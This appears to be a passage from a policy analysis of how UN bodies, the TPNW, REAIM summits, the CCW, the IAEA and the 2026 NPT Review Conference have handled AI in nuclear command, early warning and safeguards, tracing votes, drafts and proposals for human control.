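The First Committee took up nuclear questions again in October 2026. On 19 October, India's delegate, member of parliament Manish Tewari, acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to News India Times. In *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, Ballawar (2026) finds the same conviction about human judgement in a statement India made to the Conference on Disarmament earlier that year. India has therefore discussed the subject in two of the UN bodies that paragraph 3 refers to, although it did not vote for the paragraph.

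In early December, it was still unclear whether the committee had adopted a second text on AI in nuclear command, and press reports on the session's main votes did not mention one. If no government secured a follow-up text, the subject could drop off the Assembly's agenda after one year.

In November 2025 the United States asked sponsors of the yearly nuclear resolutions to submit them only every two or three years, so that delegations would not repeat the same disputes each autumn. A longer gap would suit AI poorly, because the technology has changed a great deal in any recent two-year period. But if Mexico reintroduced the same text every October and the votes barely changed, the later resolutions would add little to the first.

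### A standing group of experts

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, has proposed a more lasting arrangement. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), a speech to a meeting of Nobel laureates in Italy on 14 July 2026, he called on nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of governmental experts. The states would describe how they use AI in nuclear command and control and what they have done to reduce the risks. The group would discuss the dangers with them and consider further limits.

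Kimball presents the idea of a standing group as building on resolution 80/23. Under paragraph 2 of the resolution, a government can publish a policy and do nothing more. Officials would have to return to a standing group with new information and answer questions from people who had read their last report. If France reported that AI helped sort its satellite data, an expert from Brazil could ask whether officers still saw the unsorted data, and could check the following year whether the answer had changed.

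Kimball also suggests rules that such a group could examine. Early-warning software should have no physical connection to the systems that launch weapons. Command systems should contain automatic "firebreaks" that stop any step towards nuclear use until a person approves it. Governments should not use AI to choose targets, either in advance war plans or during a nuclear conflict. These rules are much more precise than "human control", and a state could say whether it follows them without explaining how its software works. Kimball considers keeping a human in the loop necessary but not sufficient, because a person can approve a launch based on bad information.

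The Assembly could create the group by majority vote. The closest precedent is the expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament, which the Assembly set up in 2025. Five nuclear-armed states (China, France, India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom) voted for that group in the First Committee, according to the UN General Assembly record. They evidently do not object to every expert body the Assembly creates on a nuclear subject.

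The precedent also shows where resistance would come from. Russia and the United States voted against the verification group. The American delegate said the main concern was cost, and Bjertén and Varella report that delegations examined the price of every proposal that year because the UN was short of cash. A permanent group would cost more than a temporary one. AI in command systems is also a more sensitive subject than verification, because experts would be asking about equipment in daily use rather than working on methods for inspecting warheads that nobody has yet agreed to dismantle.

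Kimball wants the group to be representative, so it would presumably include countries without nuclear weapons. Secrecy would therefore limit what the group learned, and its members could not verify what they were told. Even modest information could still be useful, because reports in a common format would make it obvious when a government declined to answer a question that others had answered.

### The ban treaty's first review conference

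The six countries that first put forward the AI resolution (Mexico, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta) all belong to the nuclear ban treaty, the TPNW. Its members met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 for their first review conference. Counting the 26 countries that have signed but not ratified the treaty and the 46 observers, about three quarters of the UN's members took part.

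The final declaration's warning about AI covers "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems", but resolution 80/23 does not list early warning separately. This matters because missile warning is one of the areas where AI is most likely to be used, and a government could argue that its radars are sensors, not part of its "command, control and communications".

The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so they did not help draft the declaration, and nobody there could explain how their warning systems work. The parties treat AI as one danger among many. According to WPXI, they also said it was imperative to end reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrines immediately. This makes the TPNW an awkward place to negotiate safer command systems, because a nuclear-armed government that attended would face a demand to give up the weapons those systems control.

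Even sympathetic groups doubt that the treaty is enough on its own. The Arms Control Association's statement to the conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), said that the TPNW had not put adequate pressure on the five nuclear-weapon States. It urged the parties to press these States to begin technical talks on good practice for AI in nuclear systems and in systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and to report regularly on their progress. Under this plan, the TPNW's members would campaign for the talks but not take part in them.

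The treaty forbids its members to assist anyone in activities that it bans, including possessing nuclear weapons. The parties could also agree that supplying AI for another country's nuclear command system counts as assistance. Austria would then have to stop Austrian companies from selling such software to nuclear-armed states. The effect would be small as long as the main AI developers are in countries outside the treaty, but the parties could enforce the rule themselves. Press accounts of the declaration do not mention such a step.

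### Whether the absence of the nuclear-armed states defeats the case

Critics of both forums can rightly say that texts adopted without the nuclear-armed states do not legally bind any country that has nuclear weapons. A treaty binds only its parties, and resolution 80/23 does not bind even the countries that voted for it. Repeating the resolution would not easily make it law either. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that a series of Assembly resolutions showed deep concern but did not prove that a legal rule existed, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained.

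Most of the alternatives, however, have the same legal weakness. The 2022 joint statement of the five nuclear-weapon States and the 2024 Chinese–American statement are not treaties either. They carry more weight than resolution 80/23 because the governments that control the weapons chose to make them. The stronger objection is therefore that a government that voted against a standard has not agreed to follow it, and its officials have no instruction to carry it out.

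Consent matters less for some tasks. The Assembly can commission a report, hold a meeting or appoint experts over the objections of Russia and the United States, and willing governments can take part. It can also supply wording for use in other forums. King's College London reprinted the operative paragraphs of the AI resolution in its briefing book for the 2026 NPT Review Conference, so delegates had the language available when they met the five nuclear-weapon States. But requiring officers in a Russian or American warning centre to check each alarm twice would need that government's agreement.

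The sponsors' best chance of moving closer to that agreement may be to win over the 44 states that abstained. American allies that host radars or ground stations can privately ask Washington questions that Mexico cannot. Belgium, Canada and Japan have already voted to continue the discussion. A new text with their support would still not be binding, but the United States would then be voting against more of its own allies. Only a few, such as Australia, supported the 2025 resolution as a whole.

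## The case for specialist bodies: military AI meetings and the IAEA

The First Committee delegates who vote on AI in nuclear command also vote on landmines, cyberattacks and outer space, and few of them could say how to test a machine-learning model. Each question could instead go to people who already work on it. Meetings on military AI would cover (a), nuclear command and control, and (b), conventional forces. The IAEA would cover (c), inspections, and (d), power stations.

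Governments have already acted on this idea to some extent. When the General Assembly arranged talks on military AI for 2026, it chose Geneva over New York. Bruun and colleagues think it wanted to use the knowledge built up there over a decade of talks on autonomous weapons. Governments also seem to have more to say where the debate is older. In 2024, 73 states gave the UN secretary-general their views on autonomous weapons, but only 31 sent views on other military uses of AI in 2025.

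Experts can also settle narrow questions that would be overlooked in a debate about disarmament. An inspector and a software engineer who disagree about whether Russia should cut its arsenal can still work out how many false alarms a camera system may raise before staff start to ignore it.

### Nuclear weapons in the REAIM texts

Each of the three REAIM summits ended with a voluntary text, but only the one from Seoul deals with nuclear weapons.

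| Summit | Nuclear content of the text | States endorsing | Nuclear-armed states known to have endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | None | 57 | China, France, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Human control; preventing proliferation | 61 at the close, later 63 | Pakistan and the United States, at least |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | None | 40 within three weeks, later 45 | France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom |

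The REAIM Call to Action (2023) has 25 paragraphs on subjects such as data, training and human responsibility. Its 57 supporters included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The Call to Action is still the only REAIM text that both China and the United States have endorsed, perhaps because it required so little of them.

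The Blueprint for Action from Seoul is more specific. Paragraph 5 of REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024) repeats the 2022 American, British and French wording on human control. In the same paragraph, the participants stressed the need to stop AI from helping states or terrorist groups acquire weapons of mass destruction, a concern close to question (e).

South Korea's Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) put the Blueprint's support at 61 states when the summit closed, and Bruun and colleagues later counted 63. China, India and Israel attended but declined to join it. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. REAIM's one nuclear commitment therefore lacks China and Russia, two of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon States, which leaves a larger gap than a commitment by all five would.

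Nuclear command was also a side issue in Seoul. Paragraph 4 of the Blueprint lists weapons, decision support in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations as military uses of AI that could deserve particular attention, but it does not list warning models in nuclear command centres.

Before the A Coruña summit, an independent commission that REAIM set up in 2023 recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use. None of the 28 paragraphs in the summit's text, REAIM's Pathways to Action, includes the recommendation. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) calls the omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals.

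That explains why the drafters left out a treaty, but not why they left out the voluntary commitment from Seoul in 2024, which Pakistan had accepted and which matches British and French policy. The drafters wrote that they were building on the Blueprint, so a government could argue that the commitment still stands. But nothing in the 2026 text itself shows that REAIM had ever discussed nuclear weapons.

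Support also fell. Of the 85 states that attended, 40 had endorsed the Pathways by late February, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, now lists 45. Several delegates said tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The drop may therefore have little to do with the text itself.

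Parts of the 2026 text could still help with (b). The participants suggested joint table-top exercises, crisis-communication arrangements and records that let investigators trace what an AI system did. Japan, for example, could invite officers from other navies to an exercise in which a tracking model wrongly reports a missile submarine's position, and ask whom each would call first. The officers could take part without disclosing nuclear secrets.

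In February, RSIS was unsure whether there would be a fourth REAIM summit. It argued that any future summit should focus on putting limits into practice, since REAIM already had three outcome documents. Governments have since scheduled the fourth summit for Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

### The US-led Political Declaration

The United States launched its own Political Declaration on military AI at the 2023 summit in The Hague. Support grew after the United States dropped the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons and made other changes, and 58 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024.

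The declaration also led to technical work, which REAIM's texts had mostly just encouraged. Endorsing governments met in Washington in March 2024 and formed three working groups. According to Bruun and colleagues, one covered testing, safeguards against errors and ways for people to override a system; another covered training and auditable records; and the third covered legal reviews and supervision by senior officials. An officer in a missile-warning centre needs all of these, so the groups could have produced guidance useful for (a) without naming nuclear weapons.

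The sentence that the United States removed in 2023 reappeared almost verbatim in the Seoul Blueprint less than a year later. The Seoul participants added that it was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which addresses the complaint that promising human control makes nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The two texts had different sponsors and supporters, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that careful wording can overcome some of the resistance.

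As a forum, the declaration depended heavily on the US government. Kimball reported in July 2026 that diplomatic efforts to advance it had stalled under the second Trump administration, which wants the armed forces to adopt AI and autonomous weapons faster.

### Resolution 80/58 and the Geneva exchanges

The Netherlands and South Korea, which started REAIM, brought military AI to the General Assembly in 2024. Their resolution carried over much of the Blueprint but left out weapons of mass destruction. The Assembly therefore addressed military AI in general in one series of resolutions and nuclear command separately in Mexico's resolution 80/23.

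The general series has been more popular. Resolution 80/58, which the two governments sponsored in 2025, passed by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom were among its 66 co-sponsors, and China and India neither opposed it nor abstained. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. Only Russia and North Korea had voted against the 2024 resolution.

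Russia objected in 2024 that the resolution could fragment existing talks, such as those on autonomous weapons under the CCW, and that it reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states. Russia had a point about inclusion, since the Blueprint came from a summit to which it was not invited. Russia also has a veto in the CCW but not in the Assembly.

Under resolution 80/58, governments met in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss the secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI. They did not have to negotiate a text. The resolution asked the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) only for a factual summary to send to the First Committee, according to UNODA's page on the discussions.

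In the report, Guterres had urged nuclear-armed states to agree that humans would make any decision on nuclear use, so nuclear weapons were within the scope of the meeting. But they were not prominent among governments' own concerns. None of the report's 11 priorities for future talks, which include data governance, combat-support systems and national regulation, is specifically about nuclear weapons. A government could discuss missile warning under the priority on confidence-building measures, but it would have to raise the connection itself.

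Open membership did bring in India, which had stayed out of the Blueprint. On the first day, India's ambassador said that accountability for decisions on the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported. The statement was about force in general, and India could make it without signing a text that other governments had written.

Kimball called the exchanges inconclusive. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) is more hopeful. It suggests that they could grow into a single permanent forum on military AI, but that the great powers' reluctance will probably make this difficult. American officials showed such reluctance in the First Committee that autumn when, according to PressAfrik, they argued that the UN was not the right place to debate superintelligence in the military domain.

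### The UN research institute's AI centre

The United States has nevertheless helped pay for UN work on military AI. In summer 2026 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, set up a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security with money from all five nuclear-weapon States. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) calls it the UN's first permanent platform on these subjects. The centre planned to open a global forum for governments, companies and researchers on 22 October.

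UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, told reporters that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow, including in the nuclear domain", but was vague about what the forum would do. The centre also has two clearer projects, voluntary guidelines for companies that make military AI and work on how armed groups misuse AI. Either could deal with part of (e) if UNIDIR extended it to nuclear assistance.

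Russia's funding for the centre is notable because Russia has not endorsed any of the REAIM texts. But paying for research commits a government to very little, and none of the five has promised to send the people who run its warning systems. The centre may be most useful for studies that need no secret information. For example, it could show retired officers simulated missile warnings that are wrong one time in 20 and measure how often they catch the error. American and Chinese officials could then discuss the results without having to explain their own systems.

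UNIDIR could also take such findings to the Nairobi summit. It has advised successive REAIM host governments, according to UNIDIR (2026).

### Autonomous weapons and the CCW

The CCW's talks on autonomous weapons touch on nuclear matters only where such a weapon could threaten nuclear forces. Kimball's example is autonomous loitering weapons, which can wait over an area until they find a target. If enough of them could hunt mobile missile launchers, they could create the same pressure to fire early as submarine tracking does.

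A CCW rule might do little about that fear, because the talks are mainly about international humanitarian law. That law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. A missile launcher in an empty forest is a military target, so a drone that reliably found launchers and spared civilians might comply with the law and still make nuclear war more likely.

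The CCW's definition of the weapons under discussion is disputed, and it could also leave out some weapons that matter for (b). In 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description, while most states wanted to remove it. Keeping the word could exclude a drone that attacked an unstaffed early-warning radar, because the attack might kill nobody. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggested adding text to clarify that weapons without lethal effects are not excluded. Bruun and colleagues report that the suggestion had wide support, initially including Israel and the United States.

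Negotiators on nuclear command could learn more from the CCW's work on human control. Support grew in 2025 for the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", partly because control and judgement are different. An officer who can cancel a missile warning has control, but needs time and independent data to judge whether the warning is true. The phrase would not specify how much time or data is enough. India and Israel had reservations about it, and the United States denied that existing law requires such control and judgement.

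The CCW's experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, ending a three-year round of work, according to a UN transcript. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, but the Review Conference in November agreed only to two more years of expert work.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but regretted that procedural disputes had kept the parties from reviewing how governments were implementing the convention. The Red Cross pointed out that 163 states had supported a call to negotiate an instrument in the First Committee a month earlier. Press accounts of the conference mention no decision on nuclear weapons. The parties already find their current work difficult and have a 2028 deadline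 for it, so they have little reason to take on nuclear command, and any one of them could block the attempt.

### AI in safeguards

The case for letting experts lead is stronger at the IAEA, whose staff already use AI in inspections. They use it to analyse open sources and large datasets and to help detect nuclear materials, according to Schiff and Ashtakala. US national laboratories use machine learning to compare unknown samples with an IAEA database, which helps investigators trace smuggled material.

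An invented example shows why inspectors might trust such software to sort evidence but not to judge a country. Suppose the cameras at a spent-fuel store record 100,000 short clips, and ten of them show a container moving when it should not. A model catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless clips. An inspector would then have about 1,009 clips to watch, 99% fewer than before. But only nine of those would show an improper movement, so a flag on its own would be very poor evidence of cheating. The model would also miss one movement, which is a reason to keep using seals and site visits.

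In this example, the inspector can look at the clip, so how the model found it matters little. It would be harder if a model combined satellite images, trade records and scientific papers to estimate a 90% chance that a country had a hidden enrichment plant. The accused government would ask for the reasons, and the IAEA might have only the number. Global Security Review's *Navigating the AI and Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an account of an expert webinar, warns that a finding nobody can explain could cause a crisis of legitimacy for safeguards.

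States have also been reluctant to let the IAEA use open-source data or "black box" software, whose workings people cannot follow. Their reluctance is partly reasonable, because open-source information can be false, and a rival could plant false reports to trigger an inspection. But a government with something to hide could raise the same objection, so the IAEA would need a standard way to test its tools and show the results to the countries it inspects.

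Confidentiality limits the data the IAEA can use for training. Safeguards agreements require it to protect commercial secrets and other confidential information. If Japan provided camera footage for inspections of its plants, it might object to the IAEA using the footage to train software for use in Brazil. The IAEA could build a separate model for each country, but each model would have fewer training examples. Sending the footage to a commercial AI company would create a further risk of leaks.

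The IAEA uses some of these tools, but in January 2026 Schiff and Ashtakala described continuing difficulty in expanding beyond pilot programmes and national efforts. That June, Global Security Review still described AI agents that check a country's declarations against satellite images and other data as only a possibility.

Safeguards also bear on (e), because even with excellent help from AI, a would-be proliferator would still need nuclear material, and the IAEA has more experience tracking it than any other international body. That protection would be much weaker in a country that kept inspectors out. Allison and Herzog worry that language models could supply practical know-how, but Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told the webinar that there is no evidence of this.

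### AI in nuclear power stations

Power companies and national laboratories are ahead of the IAEA on (d). The Oak Ridge and Argonne laboratories in the United States, for example, use AI to help design reactors, diagnose mechanical faults and organise regulatory information. Purdue University, the operator Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power and Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, have worked on "digital twins", software copies of a reactor that simulate how it behaves.

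A digital twin that only runs simulations can train operators cheaply, and its mistakes do not affect the real reactor. But Schiff and Ashtakala describe twins that researchers could use to control a reactor remotely. Before allowing that, a regulator would need to know how the software responds to a broken sensor and whether an intruder could send it commands.

The IAEA's work on plant safety also has to account for cybersecurity and legal problems. The agency could help by agreeing with regulators on common tests. For instance, a standard might advise an operator to show which sensor readings led the software to recommend shutting down a pump. Participants in the webinar thought black-box systems were incompatible with a strong safety culture.

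Commercial interest may make agreement easier here than on weapons. Shota Kamishima of the IAEA told the webinar that AI data centres need reliable electricity, which nuclear power can supply, while AI can improve plant operation and maintenance. The same interest could lead companies to adopt software before regulators know how to test it. The proposed AI–nuclear safety centre could train regulators as well as operators.

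### Inspecting warheads

The IAEA's safeguards experience does not automatically qualify it to verify cuts in nuclear arsenals. In ordinary safeguards, a country declares how much nuclear material it has and inspectors measure it. In warhead verification, the owner has to prove that an object is a real warhead without revealing to inspectors how to build one.

Engineers training a model to recognise warheads from radiation readings would need readings from real warheads, which only the country under inspection could provide. The inspectors would worry that the country had supplied misleading data or hidden a flaw in the software, and the country would worry that someone could recover secrets from the trained model. Better software would not remove either worry unless both sides could examine it.

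Supporters of a role for the IAEA can point to some experience with nuclear disarmament. Its inspectors checked South Africa's account of its nuclear weapons programme in the 1990s, though South Africa had dismantled its weapons before they arrived. From 1996 to 2002 the IAEA also worked with Russia and the United States on ways to check material from dismantled warheads without revealing secret details, but the two governments never put them into use.

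Sceptics can answer that many IAEA staff come from countries without nuclear weapons, and that the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon States to help those countries build them. Two nuclear powers might prefer to inspect each other, as the United States and Russia did under their arms control treaties. Even the TPNW, which provides for a "competent international authority" to verify disarmament, does not give that role to the IAEA. The Assembly's new expert group on disarmament verification could study AI methods before governments decide who should use them.

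### Where the experts lack authority

Kimball credits REAIM with important work but objects that its discussions range too widely to deal properly with AI in nuclear operations. The record largely supports this objection. After three summits, REAIM has produced one paragraph on nuclear weapons, and most nuclear-armed states did not endorse its latest text. The objection is weaker for conventional AI that threatens nuclear forces, because that topic requires delegates to discuss drones, submarines and shared satellites. The Nairobi hosts could set aside a session on it, which would require less agreement than another nuclear pledge.

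Specialist meetings also attract people who profit when armed forces buy AI products. UNIDIR's consultations in October, for example, were to include defence technology companies and investors. Governments need their knowledge of how the products work, but should be wary of letting them write the tests for their own software.

The IAEA, by contrast, is limited by its mandate, which does not cover nuclear command and control. Its members could amend its statute, but two-thirds of them would have to accept the change. Expanding the mandate could also damage the agency's existing work. If the Board of Governors began arguing about Russian or American missile warning, the dispute could spread to decisions on safeguards, where inspectors depend on governments for access.

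IAEA inspectors know about reactors, fuel and seals, but they also have little relevant expertise on command systems. If questions should go strictly to those with the relevant expertise, this one goes back to talks among the nuclear-armed states. Outside experts could still advise those states on subjects that do not depend on secret designs, such as how tired officers respond to machine output presented with high confidence.

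## Can the NPT's consensus procedure produce anything on AI?

At an NPT Review Conference, five of the governments that run nuclear command systems have to negotiate wording with the treaty's other members. Supporters of the NPT hope these negotiations can produce a shared standard on AI, while Rand expects old disputes to get in the way. The conference of 27 April to 22 May 2026 is the best evidence so far. Its president included human control of nuclear weapons in the first draft of the final document, and delegates from about 130 states then argued over the text for just over two weeks.

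### From the zero draft to Revision 4

Do Hung Viet, the conference president, released a "zero draft" on 6 May, midway through the second week. At the 2022 conference, delegates had no comparable draft until the last week, as Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Clock Ticks Down*. The earlier release left time for four revisions.

| Text | Date | Wording on AI and human control |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 May | Human control over nuclear weapons at all times; measures against risks from emerging technologies |
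| Revision 1 | 13 May | Human control; risks from emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence" |
| Revision 2 | 17 May | "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control"; AI still named |
| Revision 3 | 21 May | "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| Revision 4 | 22 May | The same phrase as in Revision 3 |

Many delegations supported the zero draft's wording on human control, but several thought it did too little about AI in command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists Indonesia, Mexico, South Korea, Switzerland and the Non-Aligned Movement (a group of about 120 mostly developing countries) among those that endorsed some version of human control. Cambodia stressed that no government can delegate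 the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. South Korea had abstained on resolution 80/23 half a year earlier, so the NPT wording gained the support of at least one government that had not backed the General Assembly's wording.

*Into the Final Week*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that Viet responded to the calls for stronger language by naming AI in Revision 1. The fullest account of the next change is *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, a comparison of Revisions 1 and 2 that a user of the chatbot Claude posted online. Nobody has verified the comparison, though its key phrases match those in other accounts. According to it, both revisions apply human control to "decisions to employ nuclear weapons", which is narrower than either resolution 80/23 or the American, British and French promise of 2022.

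According to the same comparison, Revision 1 cited the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces and interference in command and control as examples of the risks. Viet removed both examples from Revision 2 and added a line about making the most of new technology's benefits for disarmament and non-proliferation. Question (b), on conventional forces, therefore dropped out of the text before human control did. The new line partly addressed the complaint by France, the United Kingdom and the United States that resolution 80/23 neglected AI's benefits.

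Revision 3 was about half as long, with 45 operative paragraphs instead of 93. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, found that it no longer contained explicit language on human control. Viet had replaced that language with the phrase about "discussions on risks and benefits". This was one item in a list of topics on which the five nuclear-weapon States might "explore voluntary measures". The phrase was still in Revision 4, according to the United Nations. A nuclear-weapon State could have satisfied it by discussing quantum sensors with an ally, without mentioning AI.

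### Who objected

Little of the bargaining over the AI paragraph took place in public. On 18 May delegates began commenting on Revision 2 one paragraph at a time. They moved slowly, according to a machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026). Russia and Iran wanted to "note" efforts to improve the review process instead of "welcoming" them. Several governments wanted to add conditions to a sentence on peaceful uses that, as Egypt pointed out, came straight from Article IV of the treaty. Late in the day they had reached paragraph 6 of the operative text, and Viet told them there were "85 more paragraphs to go".

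On 19 May, Viet moved the talks into private session at the request of some states, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026). Its account of the reading stops at paragraph 14, so it does not cover any discussion of paragraph 59, on AI. Two days later, the AI paragraph no longer included the words "human control".

Two accounts name Russia as the objector. Sethi and Samudra write that Russia called the reference to human control unnecessary. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, goes further and says that Russia alone had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts. (Rauf, a former IAEA official, dates the deletion to the final text, but Elbahtimy had described it a day before that text appeared.)

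Other accounts spread the responsibility more widely. Elbahtimy mentions "states reluctant to commit to binding constraints on military AI" but names none. Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states as a group want to keep human control as a bargaining chip, although Russia is the only objector they identify. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report that the five nuclear-weapon States worked together to strip specific commitments from the draft, but these were commitments to reduce the number and importance of nuclear weapons, and they do not mention AI.

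Russia is therefore the only documented opponent of the paragraph. The other four nuclear-weapon states may not have minded its removal, and any of them could have objected in private. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had voted against resolution 80/23 the previous autumn. Still, they had less reason to resist this text because they had already promised more in 2022, and China had made a similar promise with the United States in 2024.

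Russia does not seem to reject the principle either. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* reports that Russia's national report to the conference affirms "decisive human involvement and judgment". According to the unofficial comparison, Revision 2 would have committed all NPT parties to discussions aimed at agreeing measures on AI. Russia told the First Committee in October 2025 that such talks belong mainly among states with nuclear weapons, and that view is a likelier explanation than the bargaining chip.

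One state's objection did not always remove wording from the text. Flatoff and Kimball report that the United States tried to remove support for the nuclear test ban treaty and failed because the great majority of parties insisted on keeping it. France said it could not accept a reference to the TPNW, but Revision 4 still included it. The test ban had an advantage over human control because the parties had endorsed it in earlier final documents and 38 states supported it in a joint statement in 2026. Supporters of human control had no agreed NPT wording to defend.

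Nobody found out whether Russia would have let the conference fail over human control, because Viet removed that language first. When he presented Revision 3, he asked delegations to judge the document as a whole rather than try to improve individual paragraphs, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 8* (2026). By then Mexico could hardly have restored human control without risking the rest of the document, including the language on nuclear testing.

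### The paragraph that stopped the conference

The conference failed mainly because of paragraph 15 of the final draft, not because of AI. The paragraph included the line that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on this language. Iran rejected it and objected that Viet had removed an earlier passage about American and Israeli attacks on its IAEA-safeguarded nuclear facilities.

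Viet put the paragraph in brackets, the usual sign that wording is not agreed, and spent 22 May in consultations. That evening he announced that there was no consensus. He told reporters that no single state had blocked the document, because he had never put it forward. But he called the Iran wording "a very important reason" for the impasse.

Other parties might have objected if Viet had put it forward. In the last round he also dropped paragraphs on North Korea's weapons programme and on safety at the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, apparently because Russia objected. The omissions upset Japan, South Korea and some European governments. Many delegations criticised the final text in their closing remarks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026). Meier (2026) argues that the quarrel over Iran masked deeper structural problems.

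But agreement may have been close. Rauf reports that the American delegate said the United States had been ready to join a consensus on Revision 4, and that Russia called the text "a serious compromise". If Washington and Tehran had settled their dispute, the parties might well have adopted their first final document since 2010, but it would have contained nothing on human control.

In 2026, Viet removed the subject of AI to make agreement easier, but the parties still failed to agree. Rand had feared a different problem, but AI did not crowd out other nuclear issues, and no government is known to have made its agreement on AI depend on an old dispute.

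### The plan to question the nuclear-weapon States

One proposal in Revision 3 did not mention AI but could have let parties question the nuclear-weapon States about it. Viet proposed that future Review Conferences devote one session to each nuclear-weapon State's national report, with UNODA collecting and circulating other parties' questions in advance. Kazakhstan, for example, could have asked Russia in writing whether its promise of human involvement covers the software that warns of an attack. Every delegation would then have heard Russia answer or decline to answer. Elbahtimy calls this the most concrete element in the draft and says that the five nuclear-weapon States had been reluctant to accept such a mechanism.

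Rauf says the final text moved the discussions from open plenary meetings to private ones, and thinks this defeated the purpose. Privacy might have encouraged franker answers, but only slightly, because every party would still have been in the room. The loss would have been greater, because journalists and campaigners could not have reported which questions a government avoided. The first sessions would also not have taken place until the next Review Conference, in 2031.

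At the closing meeting, the United States tried to save this part of the document, paragraphs 37 to 43 on the review process, by moving it into a separate decision. Japan supported the proposal, but China objected to adopting one part of a package, and Russia also rejected the proposal. Viet concluded that there was no consensus.

The American idea had a good precedent in the 1995 conference, which produced three decisions and a resolution instead of one long document. According to the United Nations account, neither China nor Russia criticised the questioning sessions themselves. Their argument about the package may have been sincere, because governments that had made concessions elsewhere in the text would have received nothing in return. But it would also have suited a government that did not want to face questions.

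The parties had already failed once in this cycle to reform the review process. At the 2025 preparatory session, they did not adopt the chair's draft decision on reform, as Reaching Critical Will reported in *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations*.

### The record since 1995

| Conference | Outcome | What the parties agreed or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Three decisions and a resolution | Indefinite extension of the treaty, with a resolution on the Middle East |
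| 2000 | Final document | An "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate nuclear arsenals, and 13 disarmament steps |
| 2005 | No agreement on substance | Disputes that began with the agenda |
| 2010 | Final document | A 64-point action plan |
| 2015 | No agreement on substance | A proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which the United States opposed |
| 2022 | No agreement on substance | References to the Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russia opposed |
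| 2026 | No agreement on substance | The paragraph on Iran |

The decisive dispute in each of the last three failed review conferences was about a particular region, not new technology. Even a paragraph on AI that every party liked would have been lost with the rest of the final document. In *When the Cornerstone Cracks*, Bandarra (2026) thinks the main problem after 16 years without a final document is growing doubt about the purpose of the review process, rather than any specific disagreement.

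The successes show that the parties can reach consensus on how governments handle their nuclear weapons. In the 2010 action plan, they called on the nuclear-weapon States to work to reduce the risk of accidental use. A commitment to have an officer check any warning produced by AI would be a more specific step toward the same goal.

The 1995 bargain would be hard to repeat, however. The nuclear-weapon States wanted the treaty extended indefinitely and needed other parties to agree. Rauf describes the Middle East resolution as an essential part of the package that persuaded Arab governments. Countries without nuclear weapons cannot offer that extension again, and they have found nothing of similar value to exchange for a commitment on AI.

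The unadopted draft of 2022 is the closest comparison for the AI language. One line asked governments to minimise vulnerabilities related to "potentially disruptive new technologies", without naming AI, while Revision 4 in 2026 asked them only to consider discussing a danger. The 2022 draft was also far longer than Revision 4, with 187 paragraphs on the past and 102 on the future, so its drafters had more room for detail.

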